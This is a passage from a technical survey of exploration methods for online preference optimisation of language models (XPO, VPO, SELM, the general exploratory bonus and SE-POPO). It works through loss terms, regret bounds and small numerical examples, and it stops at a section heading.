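In the earlier example with responses A and B, at β = 0.1, the reference policy produces the better response, B, once in a thousand samples, and the optimal policy produces it about 96% of the time. Suppose, as in the lower-bound proof, that the learner can choose only between these two policies. The first pair almost certainly compares A with A, so the DPO loss is the same for both policies. The bonus distinguishes them, because log π(A) is about 0 for the reference policy and −3.1 for the optimal one. XPO switches to the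 optimal policy after one round, while a passive learner needs 500 pairs on average to get its first useful label.

The bonus also lets the learner recover from a wrong label. In the next round, the rater compares B with A and has a 27% chance of wrongly preferring A. That label raises the DPO loss of the B-producing policy by 0.62 relative to the reference policy, so the learner returns to the reference policy. But each round adds one more reference response to the bonus, and with α = 0.01 each response adds 0.031 in favour of trying B. By about the twentieth round, the bonus exceeds the loss from the wrong label, and the learner tries B again.

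The same persistence wastes rounds when B is bad. If raters prefer A 73% of the time, a learner with α fixed at 0.01 keeps choosing B in about 9% of rounds indefinitely. This is why the theory uses a smaller α for longer runs, in proportion to 1/√T.

Exploration also depends on which policy supplies the second response in each pair. Once the current policy produces B 96% of the time, two samples from it are both B in 92% of rounds, and the label in those rounds gives no information. Drawing the second response from the reference policy makes nearly every pair a comparison of B with A. Xie and colleagues note that drawing both responses from the current policy can stop XPO from exploring adequately when β is small, even if the reference policy has good coverage. Their proof allows other samplers for the second response, including any fixed policy and an even mixture of all past policies, as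 long as the responses in the bonus come from the same sampler.

### VPO and the price of comparing a policy with itself

Online VPO uses the loss derived above and leaves the choice of calibration distribution open. It differs from XPO mainly in drawing both responses from the current policy.

Mei and colleagues prove a guarantee for rewards that are linear in d known features, with the weights and the features scaled so that no reward exceeds C in size. The regret over T rounds is at most of order

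$$e^{\,2C+C/\beta}\sqrt{\kappa d T},$$

where κ is the largest ratio π_cal/π_ref, and equals 1 if the calibration distribution is the reference policy. Growth like √T is what one wants from an effective learner, but the factor in front can be enormous. At C = 1 and β = 0.1 it is e^12, about 160,000, and at β = 0.01 it is about 2 × 10^44. The bound is weakest at small β, where the earlier lower bound makes exploration most necessary.

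The dependence on 1/β comes from VPO's sampler. Controlling the regret requires comparing the current policy's responses with calibration responses, but VPO's labels compare the current policy's responses with one another. To relate the two comparisons, the proof bounds how rarely the current policy produces a calibration response, and that bound is exponential in 1/β. In XPO, the rater makes the required comparison directly, so the proof doesn't need this bound.

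In a simulated problem with ten possible responses, VPO with a well-chosen α accumulated slightly more regret than a plain fit during the first 100 rounds and less in the long run, as one would expect from optimism, which tries uncertain options early. The test was an easy one, though, because it used β = 1 and a reference policy that gave every response a reasonable probability, so plain sampling was unlikely to miss a good response.

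### The same term with the opposite sign

VPO has an offline version for a fixed set of preference pairs, which changes only the sign of the bonus term in the loss. The term now raises the probability of calibration responses, and the learner is pessimistic because it acts on a reward that fits the labels but has a low V(r). Mei and colleagues show that the resulting policy has the best value against the worst-case reward among those that fit the labels reasonably well.

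*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example to show why offline training needs an extra term in the loss. Three possible responses, a, b and c, have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy produces them 45%, 45% and 10% of the time, and the data consist of one comparison, in which a beat b. The DPO loss reaches its minimum when the probability of b is zero, however the rest is divided between a and c, so a policy that produces c half the time fits the data perfectly. Liu and colleagues add a supervised term that rewards the policy for producing the preferred response, which moves all the probability to a. Offline VPO has nearly the same loss if its calibration distribution consists of the preferred responses in the data.

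DPO's own KL penalty does not prevent this, because distance from the reference policy affects only the size of each step in the DPO gradient. The step's direction comes from the two responses in the pair, which never include c, and the added term changes that direction.

In the online version of this example, the labels still don't determine c's reward, so an optimistic learner would produce c to find out. Because c would lose to a in most comparisons, the learner would stop producing it after a few labels, having wasted only a handful of comparisons. Offline, no further labels arrive, so an overrated response stays overrated and the final policy keeps producing it. Caution and exploration are both responses to the same uncertainty, and which one makes sense depends on whether later labels will test the learner's estimate.

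An optimistic last step in online training also carries the offline risk, because the final policy is deployed without another round of labels. XPO gets some protection by choosing its final policy with validation data. A trainer could also collect the pairs optimistically and then fit the final policy to them with the pessimistic sign.

Optimism can correct errors in the learner's estimate of the rater's preferences, but not errors in the rater's judgment. If a reward model that overrates long answers supplies the labels, an exploring policy may find very long answers sooner, and every new label will favor them. Caution about rewards is therefore still useful in online training when the rater is a model.

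Offline pessimism helped in one test on language models. Mei and colleagues trained three models on preference pairs built from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. DPO's accuracy fell markedly after 1,000 training iterations, while pessimistic VPO kept its gains.

### SELM and its moving reference

Zhang and colleagues deal with the unknown constant in the reward by scoring each response relative to the reference policy's average. This is equivalent to calibrating on the reference policy, and it gives the same loss as online VPO with that choice. The bonus lowers the average log-probability of reference responses, which increases KL(π_ref‖π). It therefore pushes the policy away from responses that are likely under π_ref, while the RLHF objective's penalty on the opposite divergence, KL(π‖π_ref), discourages responses that are unlikely under π_ref.

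Zhang and colleagues explain the bonus through its gradient. Written as an average over the current policy's responses, the gradient lowers the log-probability of each response with weight exp(−r̂/β), where r̂ is the implied reward. The weight is largest for responses with low implied rewards, which they interpret as steering the policy toward more rewarding regions. The weight equals π_ref/π, so the reduction is strongest for responses that training has already made less likely than they were under the reference policy.

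The algorithm used in the experiments departs from this loss in several ways. It splits a stored preference data set into three parts and uses one per iteration. For each prompt, the latest model writes one new response, and a small ranking model ranks it with the two stored responses. The best and worst of the three become the training pair. The bonus lowers the new response's probability whatever its rank, so if it ranks first, the DPO loss raises its probability while the bonus lowers it. After each iteration, the newly trained model becomes the reference, so β limits only how far the policy moves in one iteration.

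Zhang and colleagues found that α = 0.0001 made SELM behave almost exactly like iterative DPO, and that a large α made it too optimistic to work well.

The first version of their paper had no regret guarantee. A later version uses Xie and colleagues' technique to prove one, but for a variant closer to XPO than to the algorithm they ran. Regret again grows like √T, multiplied by e^(R_max), but R_max here caps the size of log π/π_ref, not the reward. If rewards span a range of 1 and β = 0.1, that logarithm can reach 10 for the optimal policy, and the factor can reach about 22,000. The bound may therefore depend exponentially on 1/β, as VPO's bound does explicitly.

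The table compares the methods, leaving out logarithmic factors. C_cov is the coverability of the policy class.

| Method | Term added to the DPO loss | Pair the rater compares | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | + α log π on reference responses | One response from the current policy and one from the reference | Error of order e^(2R_max) √(C_cov/T) |
| VPO, online | + αβ log π on calibration responses | Two responses from the current policy | Regret of order e^(2C + C/β) √(κdT), for linear rewards |
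| VPO, offline | − αβ log π on calibration responses | Fixed set of N pairs | Error of order 1/√N if the data cover the best policy |
| SELM | + α log π on the latest model's response | Best and worst of that response and two stored ones | Regret of order √T, for a variant close to XPO |

### What XPO's theorem promises

Suppose the total reward of a response lies between 0 and R_max. With a suitable α, Xie and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the policy π̂ that XPO returns satisfies

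$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi)\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2 T}{T}}.$$

The sign ≲ leaves out a constant, |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and V_max limits how much any of them can differ from the reference policy. Ignoring logarithms, halving the error takes four times as many labels.

The factor e^(2R_max) comes from the Bradley-Terry model. When one response has a much higher reward than the other, the rater almost always prefers it, so each label carries little information and estimating the size of the gap takes many labels. The factor is 7.4 if rewards span a range of 1 and 22,000 if they span a range of 5, and the number of labels needed grows with the square of the factor. Every earlier guarantee for this setting had a similar factor, and later work tries to reduce it by changing which responses the rater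 compares.

The most important quantity in the bound is coverability. For a single prompt it is

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi)=\min_{\mu}\;\max_{y}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}.$$

Here μ is the single sampling distribution that best covers the whole class. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced the idea for reinforcement learning in general. XPO does not need to find μ, which appears only in the proof.

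For a single prompt, coverability is the sum over all responses of the highest probability that any policy in the class gives to each response. Let m(y) be this highest probability for response y. If no ratio exceeds C, then μ(y) is at least m(y)/C for every response. Since μ sums to one, C must be at least the sum of m(y) over all responses, and choosing μ proportional to m achieves this minimum.

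In the example with A and B, the highest probabilities are 0.999 for A and 0.957 for B, so coverability is 1.96. The reference policy's coverage is far worse, because the optimal policy produces B 957 times as often. The bounds in earlier guarantees for passive methods grow with that ratio. The ratio can be as large as e^(V_max/β), while coverability never exceeds the number of policies in the class.

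A language model's coverability depends on how the candidate policies differ. If they differ only in how often they use each of 20 approaches to a problem, and word each approach as the reference policy does, coverability is at most 20, however many wordings are possible. If instead the class contains, for each of a million responses, a policy that nearly always produces it, coverability is close to a million. A network with billions of adjustable weights may be closer to the second case. The limit on straying from the reference policy still caps coverability at e^(V_max/β), but for a class that reaches this cap, XPO's theorem gives no better guarantee than one based on the reference policy's coverage.

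A more general version of the theorem replaces coverability with a measure that also accounts for shared structure in the rewards. If d known features determine the reward, the number of labels needed grows with d², regardless of how many responses are possible.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof starts by splitting a policy's shortfall into two parts. Write r̂ for the policy's implied reward, β log π/π_ref. Then

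$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log\pi(\tilde y|x)-\log\pi^*(\tilde y|x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;\tilde y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(\tilde y)\big)-\big(r(y)-r(\tilde y)\big)\big].$$

The first part measures a lack of optimism, and it is zero or negative if π gives the reference responses no more log-probability, on average, than the optimal policy does. The second part is a prediction error, the amount by which the policy's implied reward overstates its advantage over the reference policy.

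For a learner stuck on the reference policy in the example, the second part is zero, because the implied reward is zero everywhere and the policy has no advantage over itself. The whole shortfall of 0.31 therefore comes from a lack of optimism. The DPO loss reduces only prediction errors, so minimizing it can leave the policy far from the best one.

The rest of the argument runs as follows.

1. XPO's loss contains both parts. The bonus measures the first on sampled reference responses, and the DPO loss controls the second on the labelled pairs.
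2. The optimal policy is in the class and predicts the labels as well as any policy can, apart from chance. XPO picks the policy with the lowest loss, so its choice can't do much worse than the optimal policy on the two parts combined. The allowance for chance grows with log |Π| and shrinks as labels accumulate.
3. The labels came from earlier policies, and a new policy may produce responses that the earlier ones rarely did. Its predictions there could be badly wrong. But once it has produced such responses, they are in the data. Since one distribution μ covers every policy to within a factor of C_cov, surprises like this can't go on for long.
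4. A larger α makes surprises more expensive, and a smaller one leaves more of the first part uncorrected. Balancing the two gives an average shortfall proportional to √(C_cov log|Π|/T).
5. At least one policy does as well as the average, and the validation step picks the best.

### How well the assumptions fit a language model

The theorem requires the policy class to contain the exact optimal policy. Xie and colleagues call this a minimal assumption, and proofs in this area usually make it. The assumption becomes harder to satisfy as β shrinks, because the optimal policy then has to put nearly all its probability on the best responses to every prompt. A large network may come close, but the theorem gives no bound for a class that contains only a good approximation. The theorem also assumes that raters' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

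A class large enough to contain the optimum has a large log |Π|. If Π contains every possible setting of an 8-billion-parameter model with 16 bits per parameter, log |Π| is about 89 billion. Taken literally, the bound then gives no guarantee until the rater has made well over 89 billion comparisons. Bounds of this kind are often far too pessimistic about neural networks, so the theorem is better evidence for how the error depends on coverability and β than for how many labels a training run needs.

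The second assumption is that |log π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)| is at most V_max/β for every policy in the class and every response. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) proves that the optimal policy's log-ratio is at most the range of the rewards divided by β, so V_max = R_max is enough for that policy. Other networks of the same architecture can be much further from π_ref. Ye and colleagues measured an average KL divergence of 456.4 between two Gemma models, which implies that a class containing both would need a V_max of at least 45 at β = 0.1. The error bound grows only in proportion to V_max, which Xie and colleagues say can be measured and controlled in practice.

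This limit matters beyond the proof because the bonus becomes very negative whenever the probability of any reference response goes to zero. Without the limit, the policy in the example could improve the bonus without bound by driving the probability of B toward zero, which is the opposite of exploring. With V_max = 1 and β = 0.1, no log-probability can fall by more than 10. Suppressing B then improves the average bonus by at most 0.01, because only one reference response in a thousand is a B, while moving probability from A to B can improve it by more than 3.

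The theorem also assumes that, given the prompt, the model's token choices alone determine the finished response. This holds for ordinary text generation, where each chosen token is added to the text, but not for a conversation in which a user's replies are unpredictable. Xie and colleagues believe the DPO loss would need changes to handle such cases.

The hardest assumption to meet is that every round finds the exact minimum of the loss. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a set of features, apart from normalisation, the DPO loss alone is convex, so gradient descent can reliably find its minimum. Adding the bonus removes this convexity, and Xie and colleagues expect the problem to get harder as β approaches zero. XPO still improves on earlier optimistic algorithms, which required solving constrained problems that gradient methods can't handle. Its loss is differentiable, so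 existing DPO code can train on it with a one-line change, but training isn't guaranteed to reach the minimum. The published version of the paper calls its focus "purely theoretical" but maintains that XPO is practical.

In the two-response example, minimising the loss exactly can give a very different result from following its gradient. An exact minimiser jumps from the reference policy to the optimal one after a single round. Gradient descent starts at the reference policy, where the bonus has an average gradient of zero because raising some probabilities lowers others by the same total. If every sampled reference response happens to be A, the bonus pushes the policy away from A, but the push on the log-odds is proportional to B's current probability of 0.001. That makes it 500 times weaker than if A and B were equally likely. A language model's shared parameters could make the push stronger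 or weaker, but in this example the bonus acts most slowly on the rare responses it is supposed to find.

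## Do the bonuses in use favour unfamiliar responses?

An optimism bonus should favour responses that the rater has seldom compared. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Wendi Li, Changdae Oh and Sharon Li, 2025) argues that existing formulations instead favour responses the reference policy already produces often. The argument holds for a generic version of the bonus, but not for XPO, VPO and SELM as their developers run them, which the paper largely concedes. Those three bonuses have a different weakness, because a single training step may not help the rarest responses at all.

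### A test for optimism

Li, Oh and Li wanted a test that doesn't require anyone to estimate uncertainty. They write the training loss as the preference loss minus κ times a bonus B, so that training tries to make B large. Let π_s be the combination of all the policies that have supplied responses so far. The bonus counts as optimistic if, for each response y,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \pi_s(y|x)}\left(\frac{\partial B}{\partial \pi(y|x)}\right) < 0.$$

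The inner derivative measures how strongly the bonus pushes up the probability of y. The condition requires this push to be weaker for responses that earlier policies sampled more often. Because π_s cannot be computed, the paper uses π_ref instead.

XPO's bonus favours unfamiliar responses. Its loss adds the log-probability of reference responses, so the bonus B is −Σ π_ref(y) log π(y), and its derivative with respect to π(y) is −π_ref(y)/π(y). For a given π(y), this derivative is more negative for responses that the reference model is more likely to produce.

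Because the test is stated "for a given π(y)", it compares two responses that the current policy produces equally often, and requires a larger push for the one that the reference policy produces less often. It doesn't constrain how the bonus treats a common response relative to a rare one. Early in training, the current probabilities are close to the reference ones, so the test applies to few pairs.

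### Why the generic bonus is empty

The generic bonus is V(r), the best policy's value under the reward r, without any calibration. Under the usual KL penalty, adding this bonus to the reward fit doesn't change the trained policy. Any reward r can be written as β log(π/π_ref) + c(x), where π is the best policy for r and c(x) is a constant for each prompt x. The labels depend only on the log-ratio term, while V(r) equals the average of c(x) over prompts, so the bonus can increase the constants without changing which policy fits the labels.

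The paper then replaces the KL penalty with others from a family called α-divergences. (This α has nothing to do with the strength of the optimism.) The usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), is the case α = 1, and α = 0 gives KL(π_ref‖π), with the two policies swapped. With c(x) set to zero, the generic bonus pushes up π(y) with a strength proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)}\right)^{1-\alpha}.$$

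When α = 1, the bonus pushes equally on every response's probability, which has no effect because probabilities must sum to one. When α is below 1, it pushes harder on familiar responses. At α = 0, the bonus equals the average log-probability the policy assigns to reference responses, up to a constant. This is XPO's term with the opposite sign, and it pulls the policy back toward the reference.

Both results depend on leaving the rewards uncalibrated. The generic bonus fails because a constant can be added to every reward. If rewards must instead average zero over the reference policy's responses, the reference policy has an average reward of zero and incurs no penalty. The best policy's value is then at least zero, and it equals zero only if the reference policy is itself the best. Raising V(r) from zero must therefore move the best policy away from the reference, whichever of these divergences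 is used for the penalty.

VPO, SELM and XPO all fix that constant by measuring reward or value relative to responses from a chosen distribution. Limiting rewards to a set range would also help, since the constant could then rise only until some reward reached the upper limit.

Li, Oh and Li also extend their result to other divergences, but the extension does not hold for all of them. Their proof finds the policy at which the derivative of the bonus vanishes, which is the reference policy, and assumes this is a maximum. For Pearson's χ² divergence, one of their examples, the bonus equals β times the divergence, which is smallest at the reference policy, so the bonus would push the policy away from the reference.

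They accept that the implemented bonuses have worked, and they list all three as members of their own optimistic family. VPO is a borderline member because its push is −π_cal(y)/π(y), where π_cal is the calibration distribution. The derivative in the test is therefore zero if π_cal is unrelated to the reference policy π_ref, but VPO passes if π_cal is π_ref.

They also object that VPO's experiments use rejected responses as a stand-in for π_cal, although the rewards of those responses need not average zero. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* notes that any constant would do in place of zero, which answers most of this objection. A more serious problem is that VPO's theory needs a fixed π_cal, while the rejected responses change as the policy does.

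### Three responses

Passing the test doesn't ensure that a bonus helps rare responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and after some training the current policy's probabilities are 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01. A model computes a raw score for each response, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. One gradient step on XPO's bonus changes each logit in proportion to the current probability minus the reference probability:

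$$(0.80,\,0.19,\,0.01)-(0.90,\,0.09,\,0.01)=(-0.10,\,+0.10,\,0).$$

The bonus raises B's logit because training has already made B more likely, but it doesn't change the logit of C, the least familiar response. If training had halved C's probability to 0.005, the bonus would push its logit down by 0.005. In this example, XPO's bonus amplifies existing departures from the reference policy, including the loss of rare responses.

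The zero for C comes from two effects that cancel. When the reference sample is A or B, which happens 99% of the time, the bonus lowers that response's probability and so raises C's logit by 0.01. When the sample is C, the other 1% of the time, the bonus lowers C's logit by 0.99.

C's probability rises slightly, because A's logit has fallen and the probabilities must sum to one. But B's probability grows about 2.6 times as fast as C's in proportion to its size.

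The simplest bonus that Li, Oh and Li propose is minus the expected probability of a reference response, −Σ π_ref(y)π(y). It multiplies each sampled response's effect on the logits by that response's current probability. The penalty on C when C is sampled therefore shrinks a hundredfold and no longer cancels the gains. The logits now change by about (−0.130, +0.123, +0.007). C's own logit now rises, but B's probability still grows 2.3 times as fast as C's in relative terms.

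The two bonuses differ most at the start, when the policy is still the reference policy. At that point, XPO's bonus leaves the logits unchanged on average, while the simpler bonus moves them by (−0.074, +0.066, +0.008).

### Why XPO's theorem can still hold

XPO's guarantee holds for a learner that finds the exact minimum of the loss in every round, however weak the gradient is. Suppose that β = 0.1 and the class contains three policies. One is the reference policy. Another is the best policy if B's reward is 1 higher than that of the other two responses, and it produces B more than 99.9% of the time. The third is the best policy if C's reward is 1 higher, and it produces C 99.6% of the time.

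| Policy | Average log-probability of reference responses |
|---|---|
| Reference | −0.36 |
| Mostly B | −7.05 |
| Mostly C | −5.66 |

XPO favours low values in this table, so it first tries the policy that mostly produces B. The other two policies both imply that A and B are equally good. If B is no better than A, each comparison between them raises the B policy's DPO loss by about 0.12 on average relative to the other two. With an optimism weight of 0.01, the bonus gives the B policy a lead of only 0.014 per round over the C policy. The exact minimiser therefore soon switches to the C policy, and the rater sees C in nearly every pair.

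A policy that follows the gradient is likely to develop differently. It may drift toward B, but the labels then pull B back to roughly its reference probability, where the bonus has almost no effect. C stays at about 1%. The theorem's proof covers the first learner but not this policy.

The two learners agree when β is large. The bonus makes the objective non-convex, but Xie and colleagues note that for log-linear policies it becomes convex again once β is at least about as large as the range of the rewards, so gradient descent can find the minimum. However, a penalty this strong keeps even the best policy fairly close to the reference, so exploration helps little.

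### The proposed family of bonuses

With the KL penalty and the constant set to zero, the generic bonus amounts to the average of π/π_ref over reference responses. That average equals the sum of π over all responses, which is always 1, so the bonus cannot favour any response. Li, Oh and Li replace the ratio with another function, u, whose average can change. If u depends only on the current probability, it must stay above 1 and fall as that probability rises. Taking u = 1 − log π gives the bonus in XPO and SELM. They also propose and test three other choices of u.

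The table shows how each bonus pushes the logits of A, B and C, first when the current policy equals the reference policy and then when their probabilities are 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01.

| Quantity averaged over reference responses | Push at the start | Push after some training |
|---|---|---|
| −log π (XPO, SELM) | (0, 0, 0) | (−0.10, +0.10, 0) |
| −π | (−0.074, +0.066, +0.008) | (−0.130, +0.123, +0.007) |
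| arctanh(1 − π) | (−0.035, +0.031, +0.004) | (−0.106, +0.103, +0.003) |
| 1/π | (+1.70, −0.73, −0.97) | (+0.95, +0.02, −0.97) |

In the last row, the 1/π bonus pushes C down sharply and A up, even though it passes the paper's test for optimism. This happens because the average of 1/π rises fastest when an already rare response becomes rarer. The test doesn't detect this because it never compares C with a response that has a different current probability.

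The paper's claim that its framework "provably satisfies" optimism therefore means only that the bonuses pass this test on derivatives. An appendix gives a regret bound for the family, but the bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. It therefore doesn't guarantee that the average shortfall falls as the learner collects more labels, whereas under XPO's guarantee the error shrinks like 1/√T.

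Whole responses from a language model raise a further difficulty, because their probabilities are tiny. If a model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.7, the probability of the response is about 10^−31. The −π bonus then has practically no gradient, and the gradient of the 1/π bonus is enormous. The third bonus turns into a familiar one. Since

$$\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi)=\tfrac12\log\frac{2-\pi}{\pi},$$

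it is almost exactly −½ log π plus a constant when π is small, which is XPO's bonus at half strength.

No plausible choice of κ could make up for differences of this size. In a run on mathematics problems, Li, Oh and Li used κ = 50 for the −π bonus and κ = 0.05 for the 1/π bonus, a ratio of only 1,000. They don't mention adjusting probabilities for length, but their code presumably does. If it uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which would be a natural choice, the proposed bonuses would all behave much like XPO's bonus divided by the length of the response. At per-token probabilities between 0.5 and 0.8, their pushes on a sampled response would range from half to twice that amount. The paper's theorem would then not cover them, because it is about the probability of the whole response.

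The implementation also differs from the theory by applying the bonus only to rejected responses, to avoid making preferred ones less likely. DPO already lowers the probability of rejected responses, so the bonus mostly strengthens an existing effect. DPO's effect fades once the policy ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, but the added effect of a bonus like XPO's does not. A rare response that loses its comparison also becomes less likely, even if the rater has seen few responses like it.

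The training loop draws both responses in each pair from π_ref and can optionally replace π_ref with the newly trained policy. Without this replacement, every pair would come from the starting model, and the bonus could not affect what the rater sees. With it, "familiar" means familiar to the previous round's policy, and XPO's push, averaged over all reference responses, restarts from zero each round.

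The bonus also has to be small. Performance was stable when the bonus was between a millionth and a hundredth the size of the main loss. A larger bonus interfered with learning from the labels, and a smaller one gave the same results as plain DPO.

### What the trained models sampled

The paper's clearest demonstration is a simulated bandit with 1,000 arms, each with its own parameter, where the starting policy rarely chooses the best arm. DPO settled on a worse arm, while a policy trained with one of the new bonuses kept exploring and ended up on the best one. With only 1,000 arms, ordinary probabilities are large enough to work with, so the simulation avoids the problem of tiny sequence probabilities.

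Li, Oh and Li examined the responses that language models sampled in the last of three training rounds under the KL penalty. Responses sampled with each of the new bonuses had lower log-probabilities under the reference policy than those sampled with plain DPO. This is the most direct evidence that the bonuses move sampling toward unfamiliar responses.

A low log-probability does not by itself show that a policy is exploring usefully. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so longer responses tend to score lower whatever they contain. A policy could also score low by repeating a single unusual answer, and then the rater would learn little from comparing its samples.

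The paper's measurements of variety show almost no change. Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of responses, divided by the total number of such sequences:

| Training | Distinct-2 | Distinct-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.2700 | 0.8418 |
| With the −π bonus | 0.2694 | 0.8420 |
| With the 1/π bonus | 0.2738 | 0.8448 |
| With the arctanh bonus | 0.2730 | 0.8447 |

The largest gain in distinct-4 is 0.003, and the −π bonus slightly lowers distinct-2. A small change in average length could produce differences this small, since longer texts repeat more of their word sequences. Even a clear gain would not have shown that the rater was seeing different kinds of answer, because distinct-n measures wording, and the Olmo models kept varying their wording while their answers converged in meaning.

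Both measurements compare the new bonuses only with plain DPO. The critique implies that the new bonuses lead a model to sample more unfamiliar responses than XPO, VPO or SELM do, but this remains untested.

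## Which response should a new one be compared with?

An exploration bonus can lead a policy to an unfamiliar response, but the rater can only judge that response against another one. XPO samples the second response from the reference policy, because Xie and colleagues warn that sampling both from the current policy can stop exploration when β is small. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that the reference policy soon becomes too weak for a useful comparison. The current policy's response then wins almost every time, even if it is far from the best, so the labels provide little information about how to improve the policy.

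However, two samples from the current policy may be nearly identical if its responses have become less varied. Which problem is worse depends on how much variety remains and how far the policy has improved over the reference.

### Why a weak opponent hides progress

Under the Bradley-Terry model, labels give information about a reward gap z only through the win rate σ(z). When z is large, the logistic curve is nearly flat, with a slope of about e^(−z). Converting an error in the win rate into an error in the reward means dividing by that slope:

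$$\text{error in reward}\;\approx\;\frac{\text{error in win rate}}{\sigma'(z)},\qquad \sigma'(z)=\sigma(z)\big(1-\sigma(z)\big).$$

Suppose two responses have rewards that differ by 1. If the rater compares them directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 labels are enough for its lead to reach two standard errors. If the rater instead compares each of them with a reference response, the number of labels depends on how weak the reference response is:

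| Reference response's reward below the weaker of the two | Win rates against the reference response | Labels needed for each response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% and 73% | 33 |
| 2 | 88.1% and 95.3% | 117 |
| 4 | 98.2% and 99.3% | 760 |
| 8 | 99.966% and 99.988% | 41,000 |

This is why the guarantees contain the factor exp(R_max), where R_max is the range of the rewards. The proofs bound the error in win rates, which the labels measure directly, and then convert it into an error in rewards. In the worst case, the two responses' rewards differ by R_max, and the conversion multiplies the error by about exp(R_max). XPO's error bound contains the square of this factor.

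Xie and colleagues call exponential dependence on R_max an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model. The model's preference curve does flatten when the reward gap between two responses is large, but an algorithm can avoid the flat part by comparing responses with closer rewards. This matters most for questions with one correct answer, where the gap can be large. If raters prefer the correct answer to a wrong one 99.9% of the time, the gap is already 6.9.

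### SE-POPO: an opponent that improves in steps

Chen and colleagues' algorithm is called SE-POPO (self-exploring preference-incentive online preference optimization). It works in intervals of T rounds:

1. A fixed policy, the sampler, supplies the second response of every pair in the interval. The first sampler is the reference policy.
2. In each round, the current policy supplies the first response and a rater labels the pair. The next policy is the one that best combines a good fit to the labels with a high predicted chance of beating the sampler.
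3. At the end of the interval, an even mixture of the policies from all its rounds becomes the new sampler. The next interval starts again from the reference policy, but against this stronger opponent.
4. After about R_max intervals, the algorithm returns the last mixture.

With r̂ for the implied reward β log π/π_ref, and the DPO loss summed over the labelled pairs, the objective in step 2 is

$$\max_\pi\;-\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{sam}}}\big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y')\big)\big].$$

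The bonuses in XPO and VPO favour policies that imply a high value, whereas this bonus favours policies that imply a high win rate. A win rate can't exceed 1, so the bonus increases only slightly if a policy implies that a response's reward is 8 higher than the sampler's instead of 4 higher.

Updating the sampler also changes which responses the learner tries. In the first interval, the bonus favours responses that might beat A, the reference policy's usual response. Once the learner has settled on a better response, B, the sampler mostly produces B. The bonus then favours responses that might beat B, and the rater compares a new response, C, with B instead of with A.

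### From preference regret to reward regret

A fixed opponent gives the learner a stable measure of progress within each interval. Chen and colleagues call it preference regret. It is the total amount by which the policy's win rate against the sampler falls short of the best response's win rate:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{pref}}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[P(y^*\succ y')-P(y_t\succ y')\big],$$

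where y\* is the best response to the prompt, y_t comes from the current policy and y′ from the sampler. They prove that it grows like √(dT), apart from logarithmic factors and a term proportional to β. Here d is the number of features that determine the win rates. The bound has no exponential factor because the labels measure win rates directly.

A low preference regret isn't enough by itself. Against a hopeless opponent, a mediocre response and an excellent one both win nearly always. The following lemma identifies when win rates are a reliable guide to rewards. If the policy's response y is at most 1 better than the sampler's response y′, then

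$$r(y^*)-r(y)\;\le\;20\,R_{\max}\,\big[P(y^*\succ y')-P(y\succ y')\big].$$

The proof needs only three cases:

- If y\* beats y′ more than 80% of the time, its win rate is at least 5 points above that of y, because a response that is at most 1 better than its opponent wins at most 73% of the time. The shortfall in reward can't exceed R_max, which is 20·R_max times 5 points.
- If y beats y′ less than 45% of the time, the win rates again differ by at least 5 points, because y\* is at least as good as y′ and so wins at least half the time.
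- Otherwise, both win rates lie between 45% and 80%. The curve is steep there, and the difference in reward is less than 7 times the difference in win rate.

The condition fails when y is more than 1 better than y′, but then the policy has already made progress and will be a better sampler. If the sampler's response is within s of the best one, then after the next interval the new sampler's response is within s − 1 with high probability, until the gap reaches 1. The reference policy may start as much as R_max behind, so the algorithm needs about R_max intervals. In the last interval, no response can be much more than 1 better than the sampler's, so the lemma applies to nearly every prompt.

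The number of labels needed to come within ε of the best policy is at most of order

$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^{7}\,\log|\mathcal{R}|}{\epsilon^2},$$

again leaving out logarithmic factors, where |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions. The seventh power comes from adding up losses. The lemma contributes one factor of R_max to the error, the build-up of errors over the intervals contributes another, and the possible cost of a bad sampler contributes a third. Since the number of labels grows with the square of the error factor, each interval needs R_max^6, and there are R_max intervals.

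XPO's factor of e^(2R_max) becomes e^(4R_max) when converted into a number of labels in the same way. Ignoring constants and all the other terms, the two compare as follows:

| R_max | How often the best response beats the worst | R_max^7 | e^(4R_max) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 128 | 2,981 | 23 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 16,384 | 8.9 million | 542 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 2.1 million | 7.9 × 10^13 | 38 million |

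The advantage at R_max = 2 means little, because the lemma's constant of 20 becomes 400 when squared. At R_max = 8, no plausible constant would reverse the comparison, but two million times d/ε² is still far more labels than anyone could buy.

### What the bound assumes

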